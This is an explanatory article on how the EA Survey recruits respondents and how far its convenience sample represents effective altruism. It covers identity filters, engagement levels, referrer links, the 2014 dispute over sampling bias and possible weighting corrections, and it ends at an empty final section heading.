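# The EA Survey: how it recruits respondents and how far its sample represents effective altruism

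## Who counts as a respondent and how they are recruited

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money or career. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, describes it as tens of thousands of people around the world who give to charities that evaluators such as GiveWell have assessed. Nobody has a list of these people, because the movement keeps no membership roll and someone can read a book about it and begin giving to a malaria charity without telling anyone.

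The EA Survey is the main attempt to find out who effective altruists are. It is an online questionnaire, open to anyone who comes across the link, with questions about age, gender and politics, how people first heard of effective altruism, which causes they prioritize, what they donate and how they feel about the community.

Volunteers from two groups, .impact and Charity Science, released the first EA Survey in May 2014, according to Hurford, Reese and colleagues in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*. .impact later became Rethink Charity, and the survey remained its project through 2019. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did the analysis in 2018 and 2019 and has run the survey since 2020. In a fundraising appeal for the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities wrote that its survey team had carried out the survey since 2014. This is more accurate for the people than for the organisation,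 since David Moss, who manages the team, helped with the analysis in 2014.

Full surveys went out in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, with a supplement in 2023, so the survey is not strictly annual, although *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of survey posts on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), describes it that way. In February 2026, Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* was still summarising results from 2024, and a reader asked in a comment why nobody had run a survey in 2025.

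### Sampling without a list

A pollster who wants to describe American adults (her target population) needs a sampling frame, which is a list or set of places from which to draw them, such as telephone numbers or postal addresses. She picks from that frame at random, so that each person has a known chance of selection, and the result is called a probability sample. Many of those people will refuse, but she knows whom she asked, can spend money on following up, and can often see which groups refuse most. She also knows the country's true make-up from the census, so if young men responded half as often as everyone else, she can count each young man who responded twice.

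It is hard to know who is an effective altruist without asking, as Hurford and colleagues pointed out in 2014, and surveying random people around the world is not practical. So they tried to work out where effective altruists gather, and advertised there. This produces a convenience sample, made up of people the team could reach who chose to answer, with no known probability of selection. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a technical note from the time of the 2020 survey, describes the approach as a mixture of river sampling, which recruits people who come across a link online, and snowball sampling, in which respondents recruit other respondents.

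Convenience samples are subject to self-selection, because people decide whether to take part and those who do may differ from those who don't. McGeoch and Hurford (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, give a hypothetical example. Suppose 500 effective altruists, all men, read a certain blog, and 400 of them answer the survey. Another 1,000, all women, belong to a Facebook group, and 100 of them answer. Men are then a third of the population but 80% of the sample. A pollster with a membership list would see that 80% of one group and 10% of the other had replied, and could easily correct for the difference, but the EA Survey's organisers would see only 500 answers and not know the size of the population they came from.

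### Who counts

Rethink Priorities defines the survey's target population as everyone in the world who identifies with effective altruism or is influenced by its ideas. The published results have mostly described a narrower group, because the analysts exclude respondents who do not accept the label "effective altruist".

The 2014 results include only people who said they could, "however loosely", be described as an effective altruist. Of the 2,408 people who loaded the survey page, 1,146 answered that question and 813 said yes. The people who didn't answer are more troubling than those who said no. Anyone who opened the page and closed it again left a blank record, so Hurford and colleagues couldn't tell outsiders who saw that the survey wasn't for them from effective altruists who didn't bother to take it. Among those who answered no, 171 had heard of effective altruism and 158 had not.

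The organisers deliberately worded the question loosely. By 2017 they were instructing people to answer yes if they broadly agreed with the core ideas, even if they disliked the term or found it presumptuous to apply to themselves. In 2018 the organisers split the question into three: whether people were aware of effective altruism, whether they broadly subscribed to its basic ideas, and whether they could, however loosely, be described as effective altruists. Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, removed 315 respondents who did not indicate that they were effective altruists. The 2019 filter, set out in a footnote in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, kept only people who said that they subscribed to the ideas, that the description fit them and that they were answering sincerely. About 360 people failed at least one of the first two conditions.

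The three-way split in 2018 shows what the filter does. The analysts called people who accepted both the ideas and the description "identifiers" (2,582 people) and those who accepted only the ideas "subscribers" (302). The two groups looked broadly alike in age, gender, ethnicity and employment, but subscribers were newer and less active. Only 9% of subscribers had been involved since before 2014, against 21% of identifiers. A third of identifiers had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give away a tenth of their income, against 5% of subscribers, and a third belonged to a local group, against 7% of subscribers. Identifiers were more likely to name the risks of artificial intelligence as the top priority (16% against 9%) and less likely to name climate change (13% against 19%).

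Putting the subscribers back in would hardly change the headline figures. The share naming AI risk would fall from 16% to a little over 15%, and the share with a pledge from 33% to about 30%. The changes are small because subscribers made up only a tenth of the sample. But nobody knows their share of the people effective altruism has influenced. It may be far larger than a tenth, and subscribers have less reason to see the survey or finish it.

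It is also somewhat unclear what "identifier" means. Readers of the 2018 results objected that "could be described as" is too easy to satisfy, since it might cover people who never call themselves effective altruists. One reader had assumed she was a subscriber until she read the questions and realised that, as a regular volunteer, she would have counted as an identifier.

The invitation to the 2024 survey was broader than any of these filters. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) said they wanted a broad selection of people and encouraged responses from those who broadly identified with effective altruism or were "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely".

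### Five levels of engagement

Since a yes or no hides so much, the organisers added a scale in 2019. Respondents rate their own involvement from 1 to 5, with examples attached to each step. The wording, from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, comes to this:

| Level | Name | Gist of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No engagement | Has heard of effective altruism but does not engage with its content or ideas |
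| 2 | Mild | A few articles, podcasts or events; one book, or about five hours on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation |
| 3 | Moderate | Several of these, such as a podcast subscription or regular local events; sometimes considers EA principles in choices about career or giving |
| 4 | Considerable | Extensive contact, such as attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup; often considers the principles |
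| 5 | High | Heavily involved, perhaps helping to lead a group or working at an EA-aligned organisation; makes heavy use of the principles |

The examples make the scale easy to answer, but they also distort it. Someone in London or San Francisco can get to an EA Global conference far more easily than an equally keen person in a country without one, and so can more easily tick level 4. In 2019, 74% of those at level 5 had been to one of these conferences, and almost nobody at levels 2 and 3 had. Rethink Priorities also warns that the scale may not capture commitment, and that being active in the community is not the same as having an impact.

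Very few respondents choose level 1, probably because less engaged people are less likely to take the survey. *EA Survey 2020* gives this explanation and adds that there are probably more people at the lowest levels than at the higher ones. The screening questions don't explain the shortage, although people who have merely heard of effective altruism will tend to answer no to them. In 2019, only about 24 people both failed the screening and put themselves at level 1, while about 105 of those who failed it rated themselves moderately engaged. The screening therefore mostly removes people who take part to some degree but don't want the label.

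### How the link reaches people

To recruit respondents in 2014, the team posted the questionnaire on LessWrong, a forum about rationality with many effective altruists among its users, and in most of the EA groups on Facebook. It also went to the mailing lists of several organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, and to the alumni list of the Center for Applied Rationality. Animal Charity Evaluators, the blog Slate Star Codex and various local groups shared it with their followers, and a few individuals offered to send it to people they knew.

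GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, two of the movement's central organisations, did not distribute the 2014 survey. Hurford and colleagues attributed this to their own poor planning and to the needs of those groups. The survey link also did not appear on the websites of Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. The sample therefore depended a good deal on which organisations had agreed to share the link, and critics soon complained that it contained too many LessWrong readers.

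The recruitment effort was much larger by 2017, when McGeoch and Hurford contacted more than 300 individuals and groups. Some posted the survey link on the team's behalf, and others were administrators who had to give permission before anyone could post it. Not all administrators gave permission, so some local Facebook groups on the list may never have seen the survey. The team sent out the link on a rolling basis between 19 April and 16 June, partly because such requests take time. The EA Newsletter devoted one issue entirely to the survey.

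Each outlet received its own survey link, ending in a tag for the organisation and the medium, such as "80k-nl" for the 80,000 Hours newsletter. The software recorded the tag when someone clicked, which is how the team knows a respondent's referrer, the channel whose link brought them to the survey.

The organisers also email past respondents who left an address, and give respondents a separate link to pass on to friends. In 2024 the main part of the survey took about ten minutes, and one respondent, chosen at random, would get $1,000 to give to charity. The organisers also offered, not for the first time, to fill in some answers in advance for people who had taken the previous survey, in 2022, and given consent. This makes the survey slightly easier for returning respondents than for newcomers, which helps with tracking individuals over the years and may tilt the sample a little towards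 people who stay involved.

Local organisers also affect who responds. Under the 2024 announcement, one organiser asked Sleegers and Moss when the survey would close, to help plan how to get members to fill it in. A group with such an organiser will presumably send in more answers than an equally large group without one.

### Where people clicked and where they remember clicking

In several years the organisers also asked respondents how they had found the survey, and their answers often did not match the tracked links they had used. In 2014, only 45.1% of the people who came through the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. For the EA Facebook link, the figure was 21.8% (about 36 of 165 people). But 160 respondents named the EA Facebook group as their source, so about 124 of them must have used another link.

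Hurford and colleagues doubted that many people would lie about how they found the survey. If a friend copies the LessWrong link into a message, the software records LessWrong, but the respondent remembers the friend. Many people read both sites and saw the link twice, and people remember this sort of detail poorly. Part of the Facebook mismatch may also arise because, according to a footnote in the 2014 report, the EA Facebook group and the EA Forum share a single referrer label.

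In 2017 the match was better for the only channel with a published figure. Of the respondents tracked to the EA Newsletter, 72.73% named the newsletter. This percentage was probably based on few people, because a member of the survey team noted in the comments how few responses the newsletter had brought. McGeoch and Hurford suggest that people hear of the survey in one place and take it only when they see it again in another, and they treat the tracked link as the more reliable record. It is more reliable for identifying which link someone clicked, but a weaker guide to which part of the community that person belongs to.

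### How the referrers changed

The table lists the tracked referrers for the years with published numbers. A dash means no separate figure is available. The 2014 column covers only people who passed the identity filter, while the 2018 column covers everyone who answered.

| Referrer | 2014 | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 (35%) | 19 (2.2%) | 22 (0.6%) | 27 (0.8%) |
| EA Newsletter | – | – | 1,228 (35%) | 216 (6%) |
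| EA Forum | – | – | 441 (12%) | 1,033 (29%) |
| 80,000 Hours | – | – | 223 (6%) | 743 (21%) |
| EA Facebook group | 165 (20%) | – | 141 (4%) | 31 (0.9%) |
| Personal contact or shared link | 121 (15%) | – | 426 (12%) | 431 (12%) |
| Email to past respondents | – | – | 192 (5%) | 275 (8%) |
| No known referrer | 228 (28%) | – | – | 282 (8%) |
| Total behind the column | 813 | 856 | 3,537 | 3,566 |

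The 2017 total of 856 is well below the 1,837 people the survey reached that year, presumably because it leaves out those without referrer data. In 2018, by contrast, the named channels account for all 3,537 respondents, although more than a quarter of respondents in 2014 had no traceable link. Either every link carried a tag in 2018 or the team filed untagged visits under one of the named channels. Rethink Priorities appears to have published no breakdown for 2024.

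In the table, recruitment through LessWrong declines, recruitment through the newsletter rises and then falls, and the Forum takes over. Rethink Priorities suggests that timing explains much of the later change. Many people read both the Forum and the newsletter, and they take the survey through whichever they see first. If the Forum post goes up a few days before the newsletter goes out, many of them will be counted under the Forum. The newsletter's fall from 1,228 to 216 respondents could therefore have happened without it losing any readers.

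The same is partly true of LessWrong. By 2019, according to Rethink Priorities, 60% of the LessWrong members in the sample were also members of the EA Forum, so a LessWrong reader could easily be counted in the Forum's row. But timing is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 35% to about 2% between 2014 and 2017, because by 2017 the team had asked far more outlets and brought in some of the organisations that were missing the first time.

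The growth in referrals from 80,000 Hours looks more like a real change in who answers the survey. In 2020, 465 people already came through its link, of whom only 235 put themselves at engagement level 3 or above. 80,000 Hours gives careers advice to a large public and reaches people whom a community forum does not, so how prominently it announces the survey in a given year can change the mix of respondents and the answers to questions about 80,000 Hours itself.

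### How many people answered

Totals from different years do not all count the same thing.

| Year | Launch | Total | Who is in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2 May | 813 | Valid EA respondents only; 1,146 answered the identity question |
| 2015 | 24 November | 2,904 | Everyone reached |
| 2017 | 19 April | 1,837 | Everyone reached |
| 2018 | 23 April | 3,537 | Everyone who answered; 2,582 were identifiers |
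| 2019 | 23 September | 2,987 | Everyone who answered; 2,513 were valid EA respondents |
| 2020 | 11 November | 2,166 | Valid EA respondents only |
| 2022 | 31 October | 3,566 | Everyone in the referrer breakdown; filter not stated |
| 2024 | 9 December | 2,078 | Respondents in the published analysis; filter not stated |

Mixing the two kinds of count gives misleading trends. The number of valid respondents tripled between 2014 and 2019, but comparing the 2,408 page loads of 2014 with the 2,513 valid respondents of 2019 suggests almost no growth. Valid respondents fell by 14% from 2019 to 2020, to 2,166, but the fall looks larger if the 2019 figure is the broader count of 2,987. The drop of about 40% between 2022 and 2024 is too large for the removal of the usual share of invalid responses to explain, though it could reflect a weaker response as well as a smaller community.

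Any particular result can be based on fewer people than the year's total number of respondents, since some skip questions or give up partway. In 2024, the gender figures were based on 1,916 answers, and the findings on causes that Ballan summarises on roughly 1,850.

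## The 2014 dispute over whether the results could be interpreted

Hurford and colleagues announced the results of the first survey on 17 March 2015. Later that day Gregory Lewis, who had given the team feedback, wrote a long comment under the announcement. He did not believe most of the data could be interpreted, and thought the survey was mainly valuable as a cautionary example. He said someone with relevant expertise had raised the sampling problem within hours of the survey's launch in May 2014.

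Lewis compared the survey to a study of Oxford's Christians that relies on local churches to publicize it. The Catholic priest promises to mention the study at the end of his sermon. The Anglican vicar can't be reached, but a secretary says she will put it in the next newsletter. The evangelical pastor declines. In the results, Oxford's Christians appear to be overwhelmingly Catholic and strongly opposed to abortion and contraception. This finding would be unreliable because the mix of respondents reflects which churches helped.

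Lewis argued that effective altruism is made up of distinct groups. LessWrong had put the survey on its main page, while Giving What We Can had not emailed it to its members. He therefore expected the results to lean towards the causes LessWrong readers care about (especially risks from AI), the places they live and the way they found the movement.

The report's appendix contains some evidence for this. Hurford and colleagues note there that Giving What We Can had 644 members in November 2014, yet only 72 respondents reported giving a tenth of their income. Part of the shortfall has other causes, since many student members had pledged only 1% and the survey asked about donations in 2013. On the other hand, when 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members, LessWrong came second among the ways they had learned about effective altruism. So LessWrong's prominence in the 2014 results was probably not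 just due to where the survey link appeared.

### Why more responses would not have helped

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. In McGeoch and Hurford's invented example, 400 of 500 men and 100 of 1,000 women respond. If all these numbers were ten times larger, there would be 5,000 responses instead of 500, and the conventional margin of error would shrink from about 3.5 percentage points to about 1.1. The survey would still estimate that 80% of the population are men, when the true share is 33%.

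Weighting would correct this by counting each group in inverse proportion to its response rate, as Rethink Priorities explains. Each man would count as 1.25 people and each woman as 10. But the organisers can't work out those rates without knowing the true sizes of the groups. An analyst who wrongly assumed the two groups were equally large would weight the sample to 50% male and couldn't detect the mistake from the 500 answers.

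Lewis thought the 2014 bias was especially harmful because it was correlated with the traits the survey was meant to measure. Oversampling LessWrong readers will produce wrong results on AI risk, gender and how people discover effective altruism, whereas oversampling people with brown eyes would probably still produce roughly correct results on views about charity.

He also argued that even a startling result should barely change a reader's mind. Suppose she believes that half of effective altruists are men, and expects the survey to overstate this by 15 points. She predicts a figure of 65%, and the survey reports 90%. Either there are more men than she thought or the survey is more skewed than she thought. If she is fairly sure about the men and has little idea about the skew, she should put most of the surprise down to the skew. Lewis suggested that she might end up at 52% men. (He put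 her new estimate of the skew at 28 points, but it would have to be 38 for the figures to add up to 90.)

How far she should move her estimate depends on how unsure she is about the true share of men and about the survey's skew. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves, she should divide the 25-point gap between the result she expected and the one she saw in proportion to their variances. She should move by only 2 points if she is about 3.4 times as unsure about the skew as about the true share, and to 62.5% if she is equally unsure about both. So Lewis's example works for people who already know the community's make-up fairly well, but someone who starts with only a vague idea should learn more from the survey.

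Lewis also criticised the analysis. In September 2014, months after the survey opened, the team had pre-registered its analysis, publicly committing to a plan before doing the work. The plan was to use regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with several others, to relate factors such as where people heard about effective altruism and their moral philosophy to their donations, careers, causes and diet. Such relationships are less sensitive than simple percentages to who is over-represented. But respondents could tick several causes and several groups, which made the regressions difficult, so the team used descriptive statistics instead. He called this "a bit of a red flag", because the descriptive statistics were much more exposed to sampling bias than the planned regressions.

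### What the team's comparisons found

Hurford and colleagues had tried to find out how much the bias mattered by comparing the answers of 288 respondents from LessWrong, 165 from the EA Facebook link and 121 whom the organisers had contacted personally. If the groups gave similar answers, having too many respondents from one link would matter less.

| | LessWrong | EA Facebook | Personal contact | Marked significant |
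|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 84.5% | 76.7% | 70.1% | Yes |
| Vegetarian | 21.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% | Yes |
| Students | 33.0% | 53.4% | 45.2% | Yes |
| Support poverty as a cause | 65.6% | 75.8% | 71.1% | No |
| Support existential risk as a cause | 45.5% | 40.0% | 33.9% | Yes |
| Median income, excluding students | $50,000 | $29,400 | $19,091 | Yes |

The groups clearly differed in gender, diet and student status. The report is inconsistent about causes. Hurford and colleagues say that they found no statistically significant differences in cause choice, and they are surprised that LessWrong readers were no more likely to support existential risk (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) as a cause. But on an earlier page they say that LessWrong readers were more likely to support it, "no surprise there", and their table marks the existential risk row as significant at p < 0.001.

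The stars in the table are probably there because the tests, according to a footnote, covered all referral categories, including those the table leaves out. On the three listed groups alone, a chi-square test, which estimates how often chance would produce differences this large, gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The highly significant result therefore seems to come from the other respondents, most of whom had no traceable link. If the row counts the 301 people who ticked "existential risk (other)", only 63 (26%) of the 239 people outside the three groups ticked it. This is not very reassuring, because nobody knows which part of the community those people came from.

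Hurford and colleagues took the supposed lack of difference in causes and donations as a reason to worry less about over-sampling. The inference is weak, since the LessWrong and personal-contact groups were almost 12 points apart on existential risk. A better argument for their conclusion is that correcting for over-sampling changes some results only modestly. Lewis said he wouldn't be that surprised if the survey had over-sampled LessWrong by a factor of three. Counting each LessWrong respondent as a third of a person lowers the male share across the three groups from 79% to 76% and support for existential risk from 41% to 39%, and raises the vegetarian share from 27% to 30%. The effect on how people first heard of effective altruism would presumably be much larger. The calculation also assumes that the people who answered through each link resemble those who saw it and didn't answer.

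To check this for LessWrong, the team compared their LessWrong respondents with 432 effective altruists from LessWrong's own 2013 survey. The earlier group was younger (25.0 years on average against 27.2), had a higher share of students (46.1% against 33.0%), and had a lower median donation among non-students ($50 against $1,000). Hurford and colleagues admitted that they had not captured this population well, but suggested that it might have changed in the meantime. They still wrote in their conclusion that they had "accurately captured subpopulations relative to other surveys".

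Some of the significance marks in this comparison also look wrong. The table gives p < 0.01 for the difference between vegetarianism rates of 21.2% and 23.4%, but an ordinary test with samples of this size gives about 0.5. The differences in age and student numbers are large enough to remain significant if recalculated.

The team drew 200 names at random from the 4,247 members of the EA Facebook group and messaged each of them, offering a chance to win $250. Only 28 answered. They were similar to the other Facebook respondents in their support for reducing poverty (75.0% against 75.8%) and existential risk (39.3% against 40.0%), but fewer were students (34.6% against 53.4%) and fewer were men (66.7% against 76.7%). None of the differences was statistically significant.

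With 28 people on one side and 165 on the other, a gap has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant. The test would miss a true gap of 12 points, like the one between LessWrong and personal contacts on existential risk, nearly four times in five, so it could reliably detect only a large skew in the Facebook sample. And because 172 of the 200 people didn't reply, the 28 who did were no longer really a random sample. Eleven of them supported existential risk as a cause, so the share among all 200 could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 92%, depending on the views of the other 172. The team acknowledged both problems and called the result "hardly an actual validation".

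Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter under the announcement by Hurford and colleagues, thought the report relied too much on significance tests in general. The report called poverty the "clear leader" among four main causes, with p < 0.0001. The test checks whether support for the causes could be exactly equal, which nobody had reason to expect. He was struck by how close the causes were, with the largest having less than twice the support of the smallest (579 supporters of poverty against 296 of animal causes). Significance tests also account only for chance, so a very small p-value does not rule out a biased sample.

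### Replies to Lewis

David Moss, one of the report's analysts, answered that there was no way to know the true nature of the EA population, and that the team would have used a sampling frame known to be representative if one existed. Rethink Charity was still giving this explanation, almost word for word, with the 2019 results. It is a fair defence of the organisers, but it doesn't make their percentages more accurate.

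Hurford and colleagues also argued that the survey should be compared with the alternatives, smaller surveys and anecdotes, and that their sample was probably more representative than any one person's impression of the movement. Lewis wasn't sure. He wrote that people are imperfect at discounting bad data, so the figures might mislead them more than their intuitions would. He also doubted that the survey was worth the couple of hundred hours that respondents had spent on it. That month, an outside reader used the raw data to build *Effective altruism survey results*, an interactive set of charts. This reader didn't know whether the "indicative-only" results justified the time, but thought that people might as well look at them now that they existed.

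The team also defended the survey by saying they had reached a large part of the movement. They cited an estimate by Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists. High coverage limits bias because few people are missing. If 813 out of 1,000 effective altruists responded and 75% of them were men, the true share had to be between 61% and 80%, whatever the gender of the other 187. With a population of 2,000, it could be from 31% to 90%. According to Lewis, the original plan had been to avoid the sampling problem by surveying everyone, which he considered very overconfident for a voluntary survey.

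One commenter pointed out that the counts were useful even if the percentages weren't. However skewed the sample, at least 813 people were willing to accept the label, and together they reported giving more than $5.23 million in 2013. These lower bounds hold if people answered honestly and nobody was counted twice. The organisers looked for repeat entries and deleted the few they found. The bounds will also usually remain true as the movement grows. The donation figure is somewhat fragile, since one donor's $2 million makes up more than a third of it. Lewis accepted the argument, but said that with a couple of exceptions he hadn't found the bounds very surprising or informative.

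When asked how the data could be useful, Lewis recommended comparing clusters of respondents. Even if the survey had too many LessWrong readers and too few animal advocates, it could still show how the two groups differ. He also suggested factor analysis, which looks for answers that tend to go together. A skewed sample affects these methods less than it affects overall percentages, but they still depend on the respondents in each cluster being reasonably typical of it.

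Lewis would also have put more trust in percentages from a survey of the EA Facebook group alone. He agreed with Moss that the group was unlikely to be representative, and guessed that it skewed towards the young and computer-literate. But he saw no strong reason why people who cared about animals should be much more likely to join it than people who cared about poverty, so he thought the bias would affect supporters of each cause about equally. He warned that keeping only the 2014 respondents who had used the Facebook link would not give the same result, because many people who used the LessWrong link would have used the Facebook one if they had seen it first. Dropping them would probably reverse the sample's bias.

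### What the 2015 survey took up

Before the next survey, the organisers asked Lewis how to select an initial sample and said they planned to follow his suggestions. They released the 2015 survey to the EA Facebook group first, with strict instructions not to share it. According to *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, these first respondents therefore almost certainly belonged to the group and could serve as a benchmark for those who came later through other channels. Members still chose whether to answer, so the benchmark was also self-selected, and the organisers said it wasn't necessarily representative of the group.

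The comparison again found differences in gender and meat consumption. The organisers wrote that they couldn't detect a significant difference in donations or top cause with their data, which is more careful than the 2014 claim that respondents were much the same wherever they came from. They also conceded that those who replied were "not likely to be representative". Two years later, McGeoch and Hurford concluded that respondents from different channels differed in the causes they favoured, though not in income or donations.

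Chris Smith, a consultant who designed consumer surveys, had made more practical proposals. The 2014 questionnaire ran on the team's own software, which had accepted "7" and "John" as respondents' ages. Smith recommended a commercial package that would reject such answers, a question to catch people who clicked at random, and a trial run with at least twenty people who hadn't written the survey. By 2017 the team was using LimeSurvey, an off-the-shelf package, and volunteers were testing the questionnaire before its release.

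## Checking and correcting the sample when the true population is unknown

Rethink Priorities doesn't claim that the EA Survey is representative. Nobody knows the true composition of the community, as *EA Survey 2020* acknowledges, so Rethink Priorities sees little prospect of weighting the results to match it. David Moss has said that the survey itself is probably the closest thing to a source on who effective altruists are.

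He thinks the team can still learn something by testing particular worries. If someone suspects that the survey reaches too many LessWrong readers, for example, the analysts can recompute the results without them. This sensitivity check shows how much a certain bias would matter if it existed, but not whether it exists.

Weighting also only works on people who answered. *Survey design and implementation; analysis of survey data*, a set of notes by David Reinstein, who worked on the 2020 survey, distinguishes between seeing the survey and deciding to take it. If some kinds of people see the link but rarely answer, the analysts can give more weight to the few who did, but they can't correct for a group that never sees the link.

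### Comparison with Slate Star Codex readers

In 2017 the team checked one recruitment channel against outside data. The blog Slate Star Codex had surveyed 5,500 of its readers, starting two months before the EA Survey opened. McGeoch and Hurford compared the effective altruists in that survey with the EA Survey respondents who read the blog. The two groups matched on many demographics, but the EA Survey group was more consequentialist (more inclined to judge actions by their results), donated slightly more and earned slightly less.

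This was a better result than the 2014 comparison with LessWrong's survey, which found clear differences in age and student numbers. McGeoch and Hurford concluded only that they had probably captured the effective altruists who take Slate Star Codex surveys. They were right to be cautious, because both surveys were voluntary and missed readers who never fill in questionnaires. The differences they found are also what one would expect if a survey about effective altruism attracts the more committed readers.

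The match doesn't show what share of the sample the blog's readers should be. One commenter thought there were too many of them. A member of the team shared the intuition but had no information to correct for it.

### How much the results depend on the referrer

For 2020, Rethink Priorities calculated the share of men among people who came through each link. The share was lowest, at 59.4%, among people who used the link that respondents passed on to others, and highest, at 82.6%, among past respondents whom the team had emailed. It was 70.5% in the whole sample.

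Rethink Priorities considers this range far too wide as a bound, because the true share could only be near either end if almost everyone in the community resembled one of these two small groups. The percentages appear to represent 101 men out of 170 people in the shared-link group and 161 out of 195 in the emailed group. Dropping the shared-link group would raise the overall figure from 70.5% to 71.8%, and dropping the emailed group would lower it to 68.9%, which gives a narrower range.

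A harsher test uses Rethink Priorities' guess, made when sketching a model for future surveys, that the response rate for most referrers lies between 15% and 80%. If only 15% of the shared-link group had responded, compared with 80% of everyone else, each respondent in that group should count more than five times as much as any other respondent. The male share would then fall to 67%. If the emailed group had the low response rate instead, the male share would rise to about 75%. So misjudging the response rate of one of these groups would not overturn the finding that most effective altruists are men. Errors in several groups at once could shift the result more, and Rethink Priorities expects response rates to be correlated between similar channels such as LessWrong and Slate Star Codex.

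Moss used the same kind of check when someone from WANBAM, a mentoring network for women, trans and non-binary people, wondered whether the survey's publicity affected who took it. In the network's latest round, 40% of mentees were people of colour. Moss replied that a network with diversity as part of its mission would naturally be more diverse than the community. He also found that the share of respondents who were not solely white ranged from 17% to 28% across the referrers, apart from 36% for an email to organisers of local groups. Differently worded announcements are unlikely to have all put off the same people. But if non-white effective altruists are less willing to answer whichever link they see, their share of respondents will be too low for every referrer, and comparing referrers won't reveal it.

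Referrers matter most when the survey asks about the organisation that shared the link. In *EA Survey 2020*, 50.7% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism. Excluding respondents who came through the 80,000 Hours link lowered the figure to 45%.

This exclusion over-corrects, so the true figure is not necessarily 45%. People whom 80,000 Hours brought into the movement are more likely to read its newsletter, and so to click on its survey link. Even if every effective altruist had taken the survey, leaving no bias to correct, removing those who used that link would still lower the figure.

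A more plausible correction would give these respondents less weight. They made up about a fifth of the sample, which implies that roughly 70% of them named 80,000 Hours as important. Counting each of them as half a respondent would lower the figure to about 48%. If 80,000 Hours readers are less likely than others to take the survey, the true figure is above 50.7%. Either way, about half of the community probably considers 80,000 Hours important to how they got involved, unless the people the survey missed are very different.

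### Over-sampling of highly engaged people

The survey recruits many people at engagement levels 3 to 5 and very few below that. Moss considers this one of the most important facts about the sample. Skipped questions probably make the imbalance worse. According to *EA Survey 2020*, respondents who skipped questions tended to be less engaged, especially those who skipped the question on race, but this wasn't true of those who didn't give their location.

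This matters for the survey's best-known results, which are about causes. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that 35% of respondents considered risks from AI a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Highly engaged respondents (levels 4 and 5) rated AI risks higher and global health lower than less engaged respondents did. Among everyone effective altruism has influenced, the share who consider AI risks a top priority is therefore probably below 35%, and the share for global health and poverty is probably above 30%.

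Answers to another question in the same survey indicate roughly how large the effect is. Respondents divided effective altruism's resources between broad categories, including longtermist causes (those aimed at the long-term future, here including global catastrophic risks) and causes that help people in the near term. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human causes, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Ballan reports overall averages of 35.0% and 36.6%, which imply that about 57% of the sample was highly engaged. The table shows what the averages would be if the true share of highly engaged people were lower.

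| Highly engaged share of the community | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (as in the sample) | 35% | 37% |
| 40% | 33% | 39% |
| 20% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 31% | 44% |

What looks like a tie in the sample becomes a lead of 11 points for near-term human causes if only a fifth of the community is highly engaged. (The published averages for all the categories add up to about 106%, so these figures are approximate.)

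The 2022 results are less sensitive to the mix of respondents. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, counted the respondents who gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, and those who gave it only to a "neartermist" one such as global poverty. Among the highly engaged, 47% were longtermist and 13% neartermist. Among the less engaged, 26% were longtermist and 31% neartermist. In the whole sample, the figures were 38% and 21%. If a fifth of the community were highly engaged, longtermists would still lead by about 30% to 27%. They would lose that lead only if the highly engaged made up less than about 13% of the community. That is possible if the community is defined very broadly, but not if it includes only people who are at least moderately involved.

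The mix of engagement levels also affects trends. Highly engaged people made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. If opinions at each level had been fixed at their 2022 values, the change in mix alone would have raised the longtermist share by more than two percentage points between 2019 and 2022. Ratings of AI risk and biosecurity rose among both the highly engaged and the less engaged, so the change in mix doesn't explain the whole shift.

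Readers can avoid much of the problem by using the figures for the group they care about. A funder who wants to know what people working in the movement think can look at the highly engaged respondents without knowing how many highly engaged people there are. This still assumes that the highly engaged people who answered resemble those who didn't, but that is easier to believe than the same claim about the whole community.

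### Late and reluctant respondents

Another approach is to study respondents who nearly didn't take part. People who are less eager to take a survey tend to put it off or need reminding, so those who answer late may resemble those who never answer. The same may be true of people who finish the survey but refuse to be contacted about future ones. If late respondents care more about global poverty than early ones, for example, the people missing from the sample probably do too.

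Rethink Priorities proposed turning this into weights. It would divide respondents into four equal groups by how quickly they answered and assume response rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, from fastest to slowest. It would also weight respondents by their willingness to be contacted again, assuming a response rate of 80% among people who agreed to both the next survey and follow-ups, 50% among those who agreed only to the next survey, and 20% among those who refused. The assumed rates have large effects. Weighting by speed alone would give the slowest quarter of respondents 48% of the total weight.

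Slowness is also a poor measure of reluctance when announcements go out on different dates. Someone who answers in the fourth week may have received the newsletter that morning. Rethink Priorities therefore suggested also comparing respondents with others from the same referrer. This helps, but two people can still read the same forum post weeks apart. Refusing future contact is an imperfect measure too, since some people are happy to fill in surveys but don't want to share their email addresses.

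The 2020 figures on gender give some hint of what such a check might find. The respondents recruited by email were the most male group, and they were also among the most willing to respond, since they had taken an earlier survey and agreed to hear about the next. This suggests that women make up a larger share of the people who don't answer than of the sample. However, the emailed group must have been in the movement for at least a year or so, and people who joined earlier are more often men, so willingness may not explain why the group was more male.

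### Proposed corrections

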